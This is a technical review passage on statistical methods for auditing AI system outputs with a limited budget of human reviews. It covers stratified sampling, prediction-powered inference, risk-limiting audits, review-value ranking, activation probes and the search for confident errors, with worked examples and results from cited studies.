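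Choi and colleagues tested stratified audits on GPT-5.5's answers to 8,000 multiple-choice questions, of which 80.54% were correct. They grouped the answers into bands by the model's stated confidence, then simulated 5,000 audits for each method and budget, using stored answers in place of human reviewers. With 200 reviews, the typical error of the estimate was 4.56 percentage points when every confidence band received the same number of reviews, 2.46 under proportional allocation and 2.41 under Neyman allocation with the true error rates. A simple random sample of 200 would have a standard error of about 2.8 points.

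Reviewing an equal number of answers from each confidence band did badly because most answers fell into a few bands, so too many reviews went to the small bands and too few to the large ones. Neyman allocation had only a tiny advantage over proportional allocation, which suggests that proportional allocation is a sensible default when the auditor knows little about the strata. Neyman allocation gains much more when the standard deviation S differs widely between strata, as it does between strata with error rates of 1% and 30%. The model's stated confidence was often inaccurate, but the estimates were still unbiased because the method uses confidence only to sort answers into bands.

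### Weighting each reviewed item

With unequal sampling rates, the raw share of errors in the sample is misleading. Suppose the 132 confident reviews contain one error and the 68 unsure reviews contain 20. The raw share is 21 in 200, or 10.5%. The auditor corrects this by dividing each result by the item's chance of selection, a method called inverse-probability weighting. A confident item had a 132 in 9,000 chance of selection, so it represents about 68 items. An unsure item represents about 14.7. The corrected estimate is 68 + 294 = 362 errors in 10,000, or 3.6%.

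An item with a 2% chance of selection appears in one audit in 50 and counts as 50 items when it does, so its low chance of selection and its larger weight cancel out on average. The auditor needs to know the probability to calculate the weight. If doctors send in whichever predictions look odd to them, nobody knows how likely each prediction was to reach the sample, so the auditor can't weight it reliably.

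Every item's probability of review must also be above zero. Weighting cannot correct for items that are never reviewed, such as high-confidence errors when experts review only low-confidence predictions. Tax authorities audit some returns at random for a similar reason. Very small probabilities are allowed in theory but make estimates unstable, because one error in an item that was unlikely to be reviewed can count as thousands. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) therefore sets a minimum review probability for every item, however reliable the AI's judgment of it seems.

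Unequal probabilities are especially useful when some errors matter more than others. Financial auditors often want to estimate the share of money that a company has misstated, and a mistake in a large invoice affects that share more than one in a small invoice. In monetary-unit sampling, the auditor draws individual pounds or dollars at random and checks the invoice each belongs to, so an invoice for £5,000 is ten times as likely to be drawn as one for £500.

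Suppose 1,000 large invoices make up half of a company's sales and 9,000 small ones make up the other half. A simple random sample of 200 invoices would contain about 20 large ones, while 200 draws with probability proportional to value would select large ones about 100 times. Because the weights cancel, the auditor can estimate the misstated share of sales by averaging the misstated fraction of each drawn invoice. If three of the 200 draws select invoices misstated by 50%, 20% and 10%, and the rest are accurate, the estimate is 0.8/200, or 0.4% of sales.

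The zero-failure rule also applies when auditors sample items with probability proportional to their value. If 200 such draws contain no errors, auditors can rule out misstatement of more than about 1.5% of the total value. A bank could audit an AI system's loan decisions in the same way, using the size of each loan as its value.

### Using the model's predictions in the estimate

Besides helping to decide which items experts review, the model's output can fill in answers for the items they don't review. For example, a hospital might want to know what share of 10,000 patients has a disease when it has a prediction for every patient but an expert diagnosis for only 200. The average prediction is a useful first estimate, but it is too low if the model produces more false negatives than false positives.

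Prediction-powered inference corrects the average prediction with a random sample of expert answers. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, extended this to samples in which some items are more likely to be reviewed than others. Their estimate is

(1/n) · Σ [ f(x) + (y − f(x)) · ξ/π(x) ]

The sum runs over all n items. For each item x, f(x) is the model's prediction, y is the expert's answer, π(x) is the inclusion probability, and ξ is 1 if the expert reviews the item and 0 otherwise. Every item contributes its prediction, and a reviewed item also contributes the model's error on it, weighted to represent the errors on similar unreviewed items.

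The estimate is unbiased however bad the model is. On average ξ equals π(x), so ξ/π(x) averages 1, the two f(x) terms cancel, and y remains. A bad model makes the estimate less precise, as the formula for its variance (the square of the standard error) shows:

(1/n) · ( Var(y) + E[ (y − f(x))² · (1/π(x) − 1) ] )

The first term comes from treating the n items as a sample from a larger population, and would remain even if experts reviewed every item. The second term comes from reviewing only some of the items. For a given item, ξ/π(x) has variance 1/π(x) − 1, and the formula multiplies this by the square of the model's error.

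Reviewing an item more often reduces the second term, but the budget fixes the average of π(x). Let e(x)² be the expected squared error on items like x. A small increase in π(x) reduces the variance in proportion to e(x)²/π(x)². At the best allocation, this reduction is the same for every item, so π(x) is proportional to e(x). This is Neyman allocation with each item in its own stratum.

Suppose half the 10,000 patients have the disease and the model makes yes-or-no predictions with the error rates from the earlier example. Estimating the share of ill patients from 200 randomly chosen diagnoses alone gives a standard error of 3.54 percentage points. Combining those diagnoses with the model's predictions reduces the standard error to 1.47 points. Choosing which patients to diagnose by the best rule, which gives 124 reviews to confident predictions and 76 to unsure ones, reduces it further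 to 1.12 points. Reaching that precision without the model would take nearly 2,000 diagnoses.

The gain is much smaller if the hospital wants to estimate the model's error rate, because confidence doesn't show which individual predictions are wrong. With a simple random sample, filling in the expected error rates for unreviewed items reduces the standard error only from 1.37 to about 1.23 points. Zrnic and Candès report needing over 80% fewer labels than classical methods, but for quantities that a model can predict well item by item.

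Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, turns the variance formula into a way of planning an audit. Let n* be the number of expert ratings that would give the desired precision without any AI. Let N be the number of items that an AI has rated, and R² the share of the variation in expert ratings that the AI ratings explain. If every item has the same review probability π, it must satisfy

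N/n* = 1 + (1/π − 1) · (1 − R²)

For n* = 200 and R² = 0.7, 2,000 AI ratings reduce the number of expert ratings needed from 200 to about 65. Further AI ratings help little, because the number of expert ratings needed cannot fall below n*(1 − R²), here 60. R² has to be estimated from earlier data, so a pilot study that overestimates it leads to an audit that is too small.

In Kim's examples, reviewing two groups of items at different rates saved between about 2% and 12.9% of the expert ratings that a single rate would require. The saving was largest when R² was 0.8 in one group and 0.1 in the other. These savings are smaller than in the example of the 10,000 predictions partly because the groups differ less. Even in Kim's most favourable case, the typical error left after using the AI rating is only about twice as large in one group as in the other, whereas S differs by a factor of 4.6 between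 confident and unsure predictions.

Experts can also check an AI judge, which then marks all the answers. If the judge accepts a share s of correct answers, a share a of wrong ones and a share q of all answers, the model's accuracy is (q − a)/(s − a). Experts review a sample to estimate s and a. Choi and colleagues compared the number of human labels this method needs with the number needed when humans check a simple random sample. Using the judge reduced that number in only 6 of 56 pairings of model and judge on text questions, and in none of 56 on questions with images.

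An accurate judge can still be a poor choice for this purpose. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but using it would have required about four times as many human labels as checking the answers directly. A judge that accepted every answer would have been correct about 80% of the time and provided no information. The formula magnifies small errors in the estimates when s and a are close, so the judge must reliably reject wrong answers as well as accept correct ones.

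### When the uncertainty scores are wrong

The best sampling rule depends on the model's expected error on each item, which nobody knows. Zrnic and Candès use an uncertainty score instead. For numerical predictions, they train a second model to predict the size of the first model's errors. For yes-or-no predictions, they make each item's chance of being sampled proportional to its "least confidence" score, which is higher when the model is less sure of its answer.

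Least confidence estimates the chance of an error, but for yes-or-no predictions e(x) is the square root of that chance. In the hospital example, an auditor who samples in proportion to the chance of an error assigns 154 of the 200 reviews to unsure predictions. The standard error is then 1.47 points, the same as with equal probabilities, even though the scores are accurate.

Inaccurate scores can make an audit's estimate much less precise. Suppose the model puts the chance of error on confident predictions at 0.01% when it is really 1%. Sampling in proportion to the scores then reviews, on average, 0.6 of the 9,000 confident predictions, and each one reviewed represents about 15,000 items. The standard error rises to 11.7 points, more than three times what it would be if the hospital ignored the model. The auditor would probably not notice, because over 99% of such audits would include none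 of the 90 confident errors, and the standard error calculated from the sample would look small.

Zrnic and Candès guard against this by mixing the score-based probabilities with equal ones. Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, consider several ways of moving gradually from one to the other. They recommend a geometric path, which multiplies powers of the two probabilities and rescales the result to fit the budget:

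π(x)^(1 − r) · (equal probability)^r

At r = 0 this is the original rule, and at r = 1 every item has the same probability. At r = 0.5 the probabilities are proportional to the square roots of the scores, which is the best rule in the hospital example if the scores are accurate. The table gives the standard error for that example in percentage points.

| Sampling rule | Accurate scores | Error chance of confident items understated 100-fold |
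|---|---|---|
| Equal probabilities | 1.47 | 1.47 |
| Proportional to scores | 1.47 | 11.7 |
| Average of the two | 1.13 | 1.18 |
| Halfway on the geometric path | 1.12 | 1.80 |

Simple averaging is safer here because no item's probability can fall below half the equal rate. On the geometric path, items with extremely low scores still get low probabilities, so the choice of r matters more.

Li and colleagues choose r from data. They collect a batch of expert answers, which counts towards the budget, and use it to estimate the model's errors. Because these estimates may also be wrong, they assume the estimates are off by up to a set amount in the most harmful direction, and pick the r that gives the lowest estimated variance under that assumption. With a large enough sample and accurate error estimates, the result is at least as precise as either the original rule or equal probabilities.

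In a test on survey data about approval of a presidential candidate, sampling by uncertainty did worse than sampling with equal probabilities when the model had little training data. The robust method did at least as well as both, and moved closer to equal probabilities when the error estimates were poor. It also performed well when the scores came from GPT-4o's stated confidence in political, politeness and misinformation labels. However, a poor assumption about the size of the mistakes can put the sampling too close to equal probabilities or too far from them.

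*Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (Ma and Candès, 2026) drops the assumption that inclusion probability should rise linearly with uncertainty. OPAL learns a smooth curve from the data, choosing the shape that gives the lowest estimated variance within the budget. OPAL can therefore treat very low or very high scores differently from the rest.

OPAL also adapts the sample to the quantity the auditor wants to estimate. Ma and Candès use chest X-rays to compare how common an enlarged heart is in patients aged 40 or over and in younger patients. They measure the difference with an odds ratio, which is the odds of having the condition in one group divided by the odds in the other. An uncertain prediction matters more for this ratio if the patient belongs to a small group or one where the condition is rare.

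Suppose 80% of patients are in the older group and 20% are in the younger group, and that 20% of older patients and 5% of younger patients have an enlarged heart. If the model's expected error is the same for an older patient and a younger one, the variance formula implies that the younger patient should be about 13 times as likely to be reviewed. A rule based only on uncertainty would give them the same chance of review. In the X-ray test, matching the precision of OPAL's estimates took nearly three times as many expert labels when the labels were chosen at random and used without predictions.

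### Stopping when the answer is clear

Auditors often want to stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. An ordinary 95% confidence interval doesn't allow this, because its 5% risk of missing the true value applies to one sample size fixed in advance. If an auditor calculates the interval at five evenly spaced points in the audit, the chance that at least one misses the true value is about 14%, and an auditor who stops at the first favourable result may be relying on one of those misses.

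A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each review, with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value. *RiLACS* (Waudby-Smith, Stark and Ramdas, 2021) uses such sequences to check election results. Officials draw paper ballots at random and count a vote for the reported winner as 1, a vote for the loser as 0 and an invalid ballot as 0.5. They can confirm the result once the whole interval for the average lies above 0.5. If that never happens, they count every ballot. This is called a risk-limiting audit because it caps the chance of confirming a wrong result, here at 5%, no matter when the officials stop.

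The intervals come from an imaginary betting game. To test whether a model's error rate could be m, the auditor starts with £1 and bets, before each review, that the prediction will be correct. The odds are fair if the error rate really is m. After each review, the money is multiplied by

1 + λ · (m − x)

where x is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct prediction, and λ sets the size of the bet. If m is the true error rate, this factor averages 1, so no betting strategy makes a profit on average. A result called Ville's inequality says that the chance of ever reaching £20 is then at most 1 in 20. An auditor who does reach £20 can therefore rule out m, at any point in the audit, with 95% confidence.

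Betting everything each time gives the zero-failure rule. To rule out an error rate of 3%, the auditor needs 99 correct predictions in a row, but one error loses all the money. Betting half the money each time takes 196 correct predictions with no errors, or 241 with one. Practical methods adjust each bet using only the results of earlier reviews.

Shekhar, Xu and colleagues apply the same idea to company accounts in *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (2023). The auditor keeps drawing transactions until the interval for the share of money that is misstated is narrow enough, for example 5 percentage points wide. An AI system has already scored every transaction for likely misstatement, but its accuracy on the company's records is unknown.

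The ideal rule would draw each transaction with probability proportional to its value times the fraction misstated. The auditor doesn't know these fractions, but can use the AI scores in their place if the scores are close to them. Shekhar and colleagues' method requires a known limit on how far off the scores can be, such as 10% either way.

When no such limit exists, the auditor samples by value alone and uses the scores only to adjust the estimate. The adjustment compares each drawn transaction's AI score with the average score expected from that draw, so it is zero on average and can't bias the estimate. The method uses earlier draws to set the adjustment's weight, which shrinks towards zero if the scores are unrelated to the misstatements.

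In simulations by Shekhar and colleagues, sampling transactions by value required fewer reviews than sampling them with equal probability, especially when a few transactions held most of the money. Using AI scores reduced the number further if the scores were strongly correlated with the true misstatements. The transactions and AI scores were both artificial, so the results show how the method responds to good and bad scores but not how good a real system's scores would be.

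Gao and colleagues combine early stopping with review probabilities that change during the audit. Several language models judge each item as it arrives. The program estimates how hard the human label is to predict from those judgments, and sends the item to a person with a probability proportional to that estimate, but never below the minimum. It uses all earlier human labels to set each probability, but must do so before the item's own label is collected. This keeps the confidence sequence valid even if the language models are biased.

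On Chatbot Arena, a collection of human preferences between chatbot answers, the method needed about 870 human labels to produce an interval 10 percentage points wide. The best competing method needed about 1,100. With a sample size fixed in advance, 385 randomly chosen labels are enough for an ordinary 95% interval of that width on any yes-or-no question. Being able to stop at any time therefore seems to require many more labels, and an auditor who can commit to a sample size may be better off doing so.

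### Sharing one budget among many tasks

A company may use AI for dozens of tasks and have one group of experts to check them all. Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026), in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, study how to divide a budget when each task needs its own estimate, such as the average answer to one survey question. The best number of human labels for a task is proportional to

√( w · A / c )

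Here w is the task's importance, c is the cost of a label, and A is the variation in human answers that remains after making the best use of the AI predictions. The formula is Neyman's rule applied to tasks instead of strata. Because of the square root, a task with four times as much remaining variation should receive twice as many labels.

A is unknown at the start, so Ye and colleagues' program learns it while spending the budget. It collects a few labels for every task, then calculates how much another label would improve each estimate per unit of cost. For a task with n labels, that gain is w · A/(c · n²). The program adds a bonus for tasks whose A is still poorly known, since a task can look easy only because its first few answers happened to agree. It then assigns the next label to the task with the highest total.

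Ye and colleagues proved that a version of this program quickly approaches the best possible allocation. The gap between its total squared error and that of the best allocation shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square of the budget, while the error itself shrinks in inverse proportion to the budget. The proof covers averages of answers that fall within a fixed range. It doesn't establish that ordinary confidence intervals remain valid when earlier answers influence which items are labeled next. In the survey test, 95% confidence intervals contained the true value in 92.4% to 94.8% of cases.

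In a simulation with 100 tasks, the program matched the accuracy of equal allocation with up to 22.7% fewer labels. On a real survey with 68 questions and more than 2,000 respondents, where GPT-4.1-mini predicted each person's answers, it saved at most 4.5% of labels. The potential savings were smaller on the survey because the questions differed less in difficulty. With 2,000 labels, even an allocation based on the true values of A would have reduced the total squared error by only about 9% compared with equal allocation.

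On the survey, equal allocation gave more accurate results below about 1,650 labels, or 24 per question, mainly because of the yes-or-no questions. If nearly all the early answers to one of these agreed, the program estimated that there was little variation and moved on to other questions while its estimate was still poor. An audit can make the same mistake if its first reviews of a stratum of confident predictions find no errors. Ye and colleagues found that a larger bonus for poorly known tasks, or a more cautious estimate of A, reduced the problem.

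## Benchmark tests of which wrong answers to review first

An audit can estimate how many wrong answers a system produces while most of them still reach users. To stop them, the obvious plan is to review the answers that are most likely to be wrong. But some wrong answers are hard to correct, some do little harm, and some take a long time to check. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, combine these considerations in one score:

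review value = risk × repairability × impact / cost

Risk is the estimated chance that the answer is wrong. Repairability runs from 0 to 1 and is high when the available evidence makes the right correction clear. Impact is the harm the error would do, and cost is the reviewer's time.

Suppose an AI assistant has written two answers. One says that a drug works for all patients, although the trial included only adults. The other gives a sales figure that may be wrong. The risks in this table are made up. Park and colleagues assigned the other numbers to these kinds of error.

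| | Risk | Repairability | Impact | Cost | Review value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim that is too broad | 0.9 | 0.09 | 2 | 1 | 0.16 |
| Figure that may be wrong | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |

Ranking by risk puts the broad claim first, while ranking by review value puts the sales figure first. Even if the broad claim were certain to be wrong, its review value would be only 0.18, so any figure with more than an 18% chance of being wrong would come before it. The low repairability score is debatable, since an expert who knew the trial could fix the claim by adding "in adults".

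Working down the ranking gives the highest total value when every review takes the same time, but it may not when review times differ. Suppose an expert has 60 minutes. Checking one answer takes 10 minutes and would prevent 1 unit of harm, or 0.1 per minute. Checking another takes all 60 minutes and would prevent 5 units, or about 0.083 per minute. An expert who follows the ranking checks the 10-minute answer first, has too little time left for the other, and prevents 1 unit of harm instead of 5.

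Computer scientists call this the knapsack problem, after the task of packing the most valuable objects into a bag of limited size. No known method solves every large case quickly. Reviewing answers in order of value per minute, highest first, is a good shortcut if each review takes only a small part of the time budget, because the total value falls short of the best possible by at most the value of the first answer that doesn't fit.

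### Ranking by risk and ranking by value

Park and colleagues tested their score on 720 answers built from 60 facts in financial reports and 60 scientific claims. Half the answers were correct. The researchers made each of the others wrong in one of five ways, such as changing a number or turning "rose" into "fell". They matched the style of the correct and wrong answers so that a ranking could not succeed based on wording.

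With a budget of 20%, or 144 reviews, even a perfect ranking would leave 216 of the 360 wrong answers (60%) unreviewed. Both rankings came very close to that limit. A program then corrected the reviewed answers wherever the evidence required a correction. It could correct about 43 of the answers selected by the risk ranking and about 102 of those selected by the value ranking.

| Share of answers reviewed | Wrong answers unreviewed: risk | Wrong answers unreviewed: value | Still wrong after repair: risk | Still wrong after repair: value |
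|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.989 | 0.903 |
| 10% | 0.801 | 0.800 | 0.962 | 0.828 |
| 20% | 0.605 | 0.600 | 0.881 | 0.716 |
| 40% | 0.274 | 0.219 | 0.704 | 0.556 |

Part of this gain comes from the test's design. The researchers set repairability by type of error, and the type also largely determined whether the program could make a repair. The value ranking relied on an estimate of each answer's type, but it included information about which types were worth finding. The next table shows what happened to each type in one run with a 20% budget.

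| Type of error | Repairability score | Impact score | Program could repair | Left unreviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed number | 1.00 | 1 | 60 of 60 | 7% |
| Reversed direction | 0.81 | 1 | 60 of 60 | 50% |
| Unsupported addition | 0.42 | 2 | 32 of 60 | 78% |
| Wrong conclusion | 0.20 | 3 | 0 of 120 | 62.5% |
| Claim too broad | 0.09 | 2 | 0 of 60 | 100% |

The value ranking sent none of the 60 overbroad claims to a reviewer. With errors weighted by impact, it left 67% of the weighted total unreviewed, compared with 55% for the risk ranking.

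The scoring also gave no credit for withholding an answer or warning the user, which reviewers can often do even when they can't correct the answer. If that counts as success, the two rankings are practically tied, at 0.605 and 0.600. The case for ranking by value is therefore strongest where users must get a corrected answer, and weak where a refusal would be enough.

The result also depends on the assigned scores. Repairability is the product of two ratings, one for whether the evidence contains the correction and one for how clear the correction is. When Park and colleagues raised both ratings by 0.2, the share still wrong after repair rose to 0.888, slightly higher than with the risk ranking. The method was more robust to random changes in the ratings, and still beat the risk ranking in 84% of trials with changes of up to 0.3 either way.

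The risk ranking was also a weak baseline. Of the roughly 142 wrong answers it selected, 43 were repairable, whereas 142 wrong answers chosen at random would have included about 63 repairable ones. With a stronger risk score, 76.7% of the wrong answers remained after repair under the risk ranking and 66.7% under the review-value ranking, so review value's advantage was 10 points instead of 16.5. Leaving impact out of the review-value formula reduced the share to 60.0%, because impact moves serious errors up the ranking even when the program can't repair them.

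Few systems in use get half their answers wrong. In a version of the test where 5% of the answers were wrong, the risk ranking left 0.632 after repair and the value ranking left 0.551.

### Risk scores from a model's internal activity

Any ranking of this kind needs a good estimate of risk. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, compared two ways of getting one from the same model. Three open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters solved problems from GSM8K (school mathematics) and MATH (competition mathematics), and each then judged whether its own answers were correct. The first estimate, the judge score, is the probability the model gives to "yes" rather than "no" when judging an answer. The second comes from a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) just before the model answers "yes" or "no". Gulati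 and Wunder trained each probe on thousands of answers already marked right or wrong.

The table shows the share of all errors that each score caught when 5% of answers went to review. The "most possible" column shows the share that a perfect ranking would catch.

| Model and problems | Error rate | Most possible | Judge score | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, GSM8K | 6% | 82% | 26% | 49% |
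| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 8% | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 18% | 28% | 12% | 23% |
| Gemma 3 12B, MATH | 18% | 27% | 20% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 27% | 19% | 16% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 49% | 10% | 8% | 10% |

The probe's low score in the last row is close to the best any ranking could achieve. When half the answers are wrong, reviewing one in 20 can catch at most a tenth of the errors, and nearly every answer the probe selected for review was wrong.

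The probe's advantage shrank as the budget grew. With a 10% budget, it was clearly ahead in four of the six cases. With a 20% budget, it was no longer clearly ahead for Gemma and Qwen on GSM8K, but it stayed ahead on MATH and for Llama on GSM8K.

Catching more errors lowers the error rate among the answers that go out unreviewed, which is

p · (1 − R) / (1 − b)

where p is the original error rate, R the share of errors caught and b the share of answers reviewed. For Gemma on GSM8K, the probe caught 22 points more of the errors than the judge score, but the error rate among unreviewed answers fell only from 4.7% to 3.3%. For Llama on the same problems, a gain of 11 points reduced it from 16.5% to 14.5%, because Llama made more errors to begin with. These calculations rely on knowing every correct answer. In a working system, someone would have to estimate the remaining error rate from a random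 sample.

Researchers often compare risk scores by AUC, the measure used in the tests of semantic entropy. Gulati and Wunder proved that, for a given error rate, AUC depends only on the average share of errors caught across all review budgets from 0 to 100%. AUC can therefore mislead a team that can review only 5% of answers. For Qwen on GSM8K, the judge score had a slightly higher AUC than the probe (0.873 against 0.858), but at a 5% budget the probe caught 40% of errors and the judge score caught 31%.

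The probes did worse in all six cases when Gulati and Wunder trained them on one set of problems and used them on the other, with AUC falling by 0.04 to 0.27. Switching sets also changed the model's numerical precision and the maximum length of its answers, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of these three changes. The judge score, which needs no training, beat the transferred probe in five of the six cases. In the worst case, Llama on MATH, the transferred probe had an AUC of 0.595 and the judge score 0.696. A team that changes its data or settings would therefore need newly marked answers before trusting an old probe.

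Another experiment supports the distinction between risk and repairability without assigning repairability by hand. The researchers had the model solve each selected problem five more times and took the most common answer, instead of sending risky answers to a person. Retrying all 1,308 of Llama's GSM8K problems this way corrected 120 wrong answers and made 28 right answers wrong. When only 10% of the problems could be retried, using the probe to choose them raised accuracy from 82.5% to about 85.4%. Choosing the problems that retrying would correct would have raised it to 91.7%. Some of that gap comes from errors the probe missed, and some from errors it found that five more attempts didn't fix.

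### A second model as critic

A team without access to a model's activations can use another model to look for the first model's errors. *ACT as Human* (Lin, Shi and colleagues, 2025) introduces Annotation with Critical Thinking (ACT), in which GPT-4o labels images and texts. A critic then examines each item with its label, reasons step by step, and estimates the probability that the label is wrong. People review the labels with the highest estimated probability of error.

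In the main tests, the share of labels reviewed equalled GPT-4o's error rate, so a perfect critic would have found every error. Random review would catch a share of the errors about equal to the share of labels reviewed. The other percentages below are calculated from the researchers' counts of correct labels sent to review.

| Task | Labels reviewed | Errors caught: GPT-4o checks itself | Errors caught: best other model |
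|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects | 12% | about 50% | about 52% |
| Clothing | 22% | about 50% | about 53% |
| Car models | 10% | 24% | 34% |
| Emotion in tweets | 18% | 48% | 49% |
| Irony in tweets | 34% | 39% | 53% |
| Radiology questions | 30% | 57% | 60% |

On most tasks the critic found far more errors than random review would, but still missed about half. GPT-4o was barely better than chance at finding its own errors about irony, while another model did much better. The last column somewhat overstates the critics' performance, because the researchers picked the best critic for each task after seeing the results. For new tasks, they suggest testing several models on a small human-labelled set, then using the most accurate as the labeller and the runner-up as the critic.

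As the review budget grew, the share of errors corrected rose quickly at first and then levelled off. On most tasks, some errors remained until people had reviewed nearly everything. The models date from 2024, and newer ones would probably make fewer errors. It is less clear whether critics would find a larger share of those errors, since they may be harder to spot.

Lin and colleagues also used the corrected labels to train smaller models. A sampling method that suits audits worked poorly for this purpose on the car photographs. They chose labels for review with probability proportional to the critic's estimate, then applied inverse-probability weights. A few of the reviewed labels had a tiny chance of being selected, so they got enormous weights, and the resulting classifier was 11.5% accurate. When people instead reviewed the labels with the highest estimates, accuracy was 86%, close to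 the 88% achieved with only human labels.

### Searching for confident errors

Rankings based on a model's own uncertainty reach its confident errors last. Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, designed a search for these errors that needs only the model's predictions and confidence. It relies on the idea that confident errors cluster. If a model learned about dogs only from photographs of black dogs, for example, it may call white dogs cats, and finding one such error suggests where to look for others. The search works as follows:

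1. Choose a class in which false positives are costly, and collect all the items that the model put in that class with confidence above 65%.
2. Divide them into groups with similar features and similar confidence, and describe each group by a short rule, such as the image patches its members share.
3. Ask for the correct label of one random item from each group.
4. Score every group by its average reward so far plus a bonus for having had few reviews. An error earns a reward of 1, less a small charge for the cost of the review.
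5. Review a random item from the group with the highest score, then return to step 4 until the budget runs out.

Steps 3 to 5 are a bandit algorithm, named after casino slot machines ("one-armed bandits"), where a gambler has to choose between a machine that has paid well and machines that might pay better. The basic form of the bonus is √(2 · ln N / n), where N is the total number of reviews and n is the number in that group. Suppose after 100 reviews, one group has an average reward of 0.4 from 25 reviews, and another has 0.1 from only 4. Their scores are 0.4 + 0.61 = 1.01 and 0.1 + 1.52 = 1.62, so the group with fewer reviews comes next.

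Each group also runs out of errors as the search removes them, so the algorithm gives less weight to older results. If a group had 40 unreviewed items after an earlier result and has 20 now, that result counts half as much as a new one.

Lakkaraju and colleagues tested the search on three text datasets and one dataset of cat and dog photographs, reviewing 20% of the confident predictions. In the photographs used for training, all the dogs were black and none of the cats were. The search often selected photographs from groups of white chihuahuas and brown dogs, and seldom from a group of white cats, which the model usually got right. On all four datasets, the search earned more total reward than choosing items at random, choosing the least confident items first, or choosing items unlike the training data.

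The tests suited the method because both ways of setting them up tend to produce clusters of related errors. For three of the datasets, the researchers removed particular kinds of examples from the training data. For the fourth, they trained the model on reviews of electronics and used it on reviews of books. Lakkaraju and colleagues state that no such search could do better than chance if confident errors were scattered at random, or if the available features couldn't tell them apart from correct predictions.

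Bansal and Weld (2018), in *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns*, objected that the reward counts every error equally. A search can score highly by finding the same fault repeatedly, which teaches people little about the model's other weaknesses. They proposed rewarding errors that are similar to many of the items the model is likely to receive, and reported that a search using this measure beat bandit methods on four datasets.

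Maurer and Bennette (2018), in *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence*, then found that reviewing the least confident predictions scored higher on Bansal and Weld's own measure on all four datasets. The measure gives credit for finding errors near confident predictions, even if the model was not confident in the errors themselves, so a search that finds many easy errors scores well.

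They also criticised the 65% threshold. If a model's confidence is accurate, 35% of the predictions it makes with 65% confidence are wrong, so finding those errors adds nothing to what the confidence scores already show. *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors* (Bennette, Maurer and Sisti, 2020) measured searches by dividing the number of errors found by the number expected from the model's confidence. Finding 15 errors in 50 predictions gives a ratio of 1 if the model made them with 70% confidence, and 3 if it made them with 90% confidence.

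They repeated the searches 1,000 times on each of three image datasets, reviewing 50 of 2,000 confident predictions each time. On two of the datasets, the searches by Lakkaraju and colleagues and by Bansal and Weld found errors at close to the expected rate. On the third, where the model was badly overconfident, these searches found errors at nearly twice the expected rate, but so did random selection. This is a serious criticism, although 50 reviews cover only 2.5% of the predictions and give a bandit algorithm little chance to learn which groups contain errors.

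Bennette and colleagues proposed a search that measures how much a program must alter an image before the model changes its prediction. It selects images that need unusually little alteration given the model's confidence. On the cat and dog photographs, it found four times the expected number of errors after 20 reviews and more than twice the expected number after 50. The first errors it found were mostly dogs with light fur or on light backgrounds, which would help a developer see what was missing from the training data.

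Reviewing the least confident predictions still found more errors in total. A hospital that can review only 50 predictions and wants to catch mistakes today would do better with that method, while a developer looking for an unknown fault would learn more from the search by Bennette and colleagues. People can also look for such faults without a fixed pool of items. In *Contradict the Machine*, Vandenhof and Law gave crowd workers simple rules that approximate a model's confident predictions and asked them to think of cases that break the rules.

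### Stored answers in place of reviewers

The ranking tests and the algorithmic searches all used simulated reviewers. When a method selected an item, a program looked up the correct answer or applied a fixed repair. These simulated reviewers never miss an error, change a right answer to a wrong one, or get tired. In most of the tests, they also spend the same time on every item.

Even the repairs that Park and colleagues treated as certain were open to dispute. They asked six language models whether a sample of repairs had reduced users' exposure to wrong answers. The models agreed that they had in 84% of judgments overall, but in only 38 of 60 for changed numbers, the type with a repairability score of 1. The researchers suspect that some models didn't accept a calculation as evidence. Human reviewers might dispute different repairs, and the test doesn't show which ones.

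Reviewers' mistakes could also change which ranking is best. For Qwen on GSM8K, ranking by the probe put 40 of every 100 errors under review, and ranking by the judge score put 31. If reviewers noticed 90% of the errors in both sets, they would catch 36 with the probe and about 28 with the judge score. But the probe may select errors that are harder for people to see. If reviewers noticed only 60% of those, they would catch 24, and the probe would let more wrong answers through than the judge score even though it did better on the benchmark.

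## Simulated experiments on choosing which explanations to correct

A ranking designed to find wrong answers misses right answers that rely on a shortcut. The example of the 10,000 predictions included 900 such answers, and correcting the explanations for a few of them might have taught the model to stop using the shortcut. Early systems for correcting explanations, such as Teso and Kersting's CAIPI, still selected predictions by the model's uncertainty about the answer, so their reviewers would have seen none of the 900.

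Later methods use explanations to choose which items to review. Experiments on these methods have had mixed results, and nearly all used stored corrections instead of a reviewer.

*Beyond Labels* (Yao, Jindal and colleagues, 2023) used explanations that people had written for earlier items to choose which items to label next. Its program compared each unlabelled item with those explanations, ranked the items by average similarity, and picked some at equal intervals down the ranking to keep the batch varied. In 80 simulated runs on judging whether one sentence follows from another, the model trained on these items averaged 55% accuracy after 180 labels and 72% after 450, better than with random choice or with choosing the model's least probable answers. However, the program never examined the model's own explanations, so it could not identify predictions made for unsound reasons.

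In *ELAD*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2024) used a model's reasoning to choose which questions to correct. They had a small language model, LLaMA-2-7B, reason step by step, and compared its answers with and without each step. A question scored higher if removing steps left the answer unchanged, and higher still if repeated runs gave different answers. GPT-3.5 then corrected the reasoning on the highest-scoring questions. If removing a step doesn't change the answer, the written reasoning may not have produced it, but the question may also be easy.

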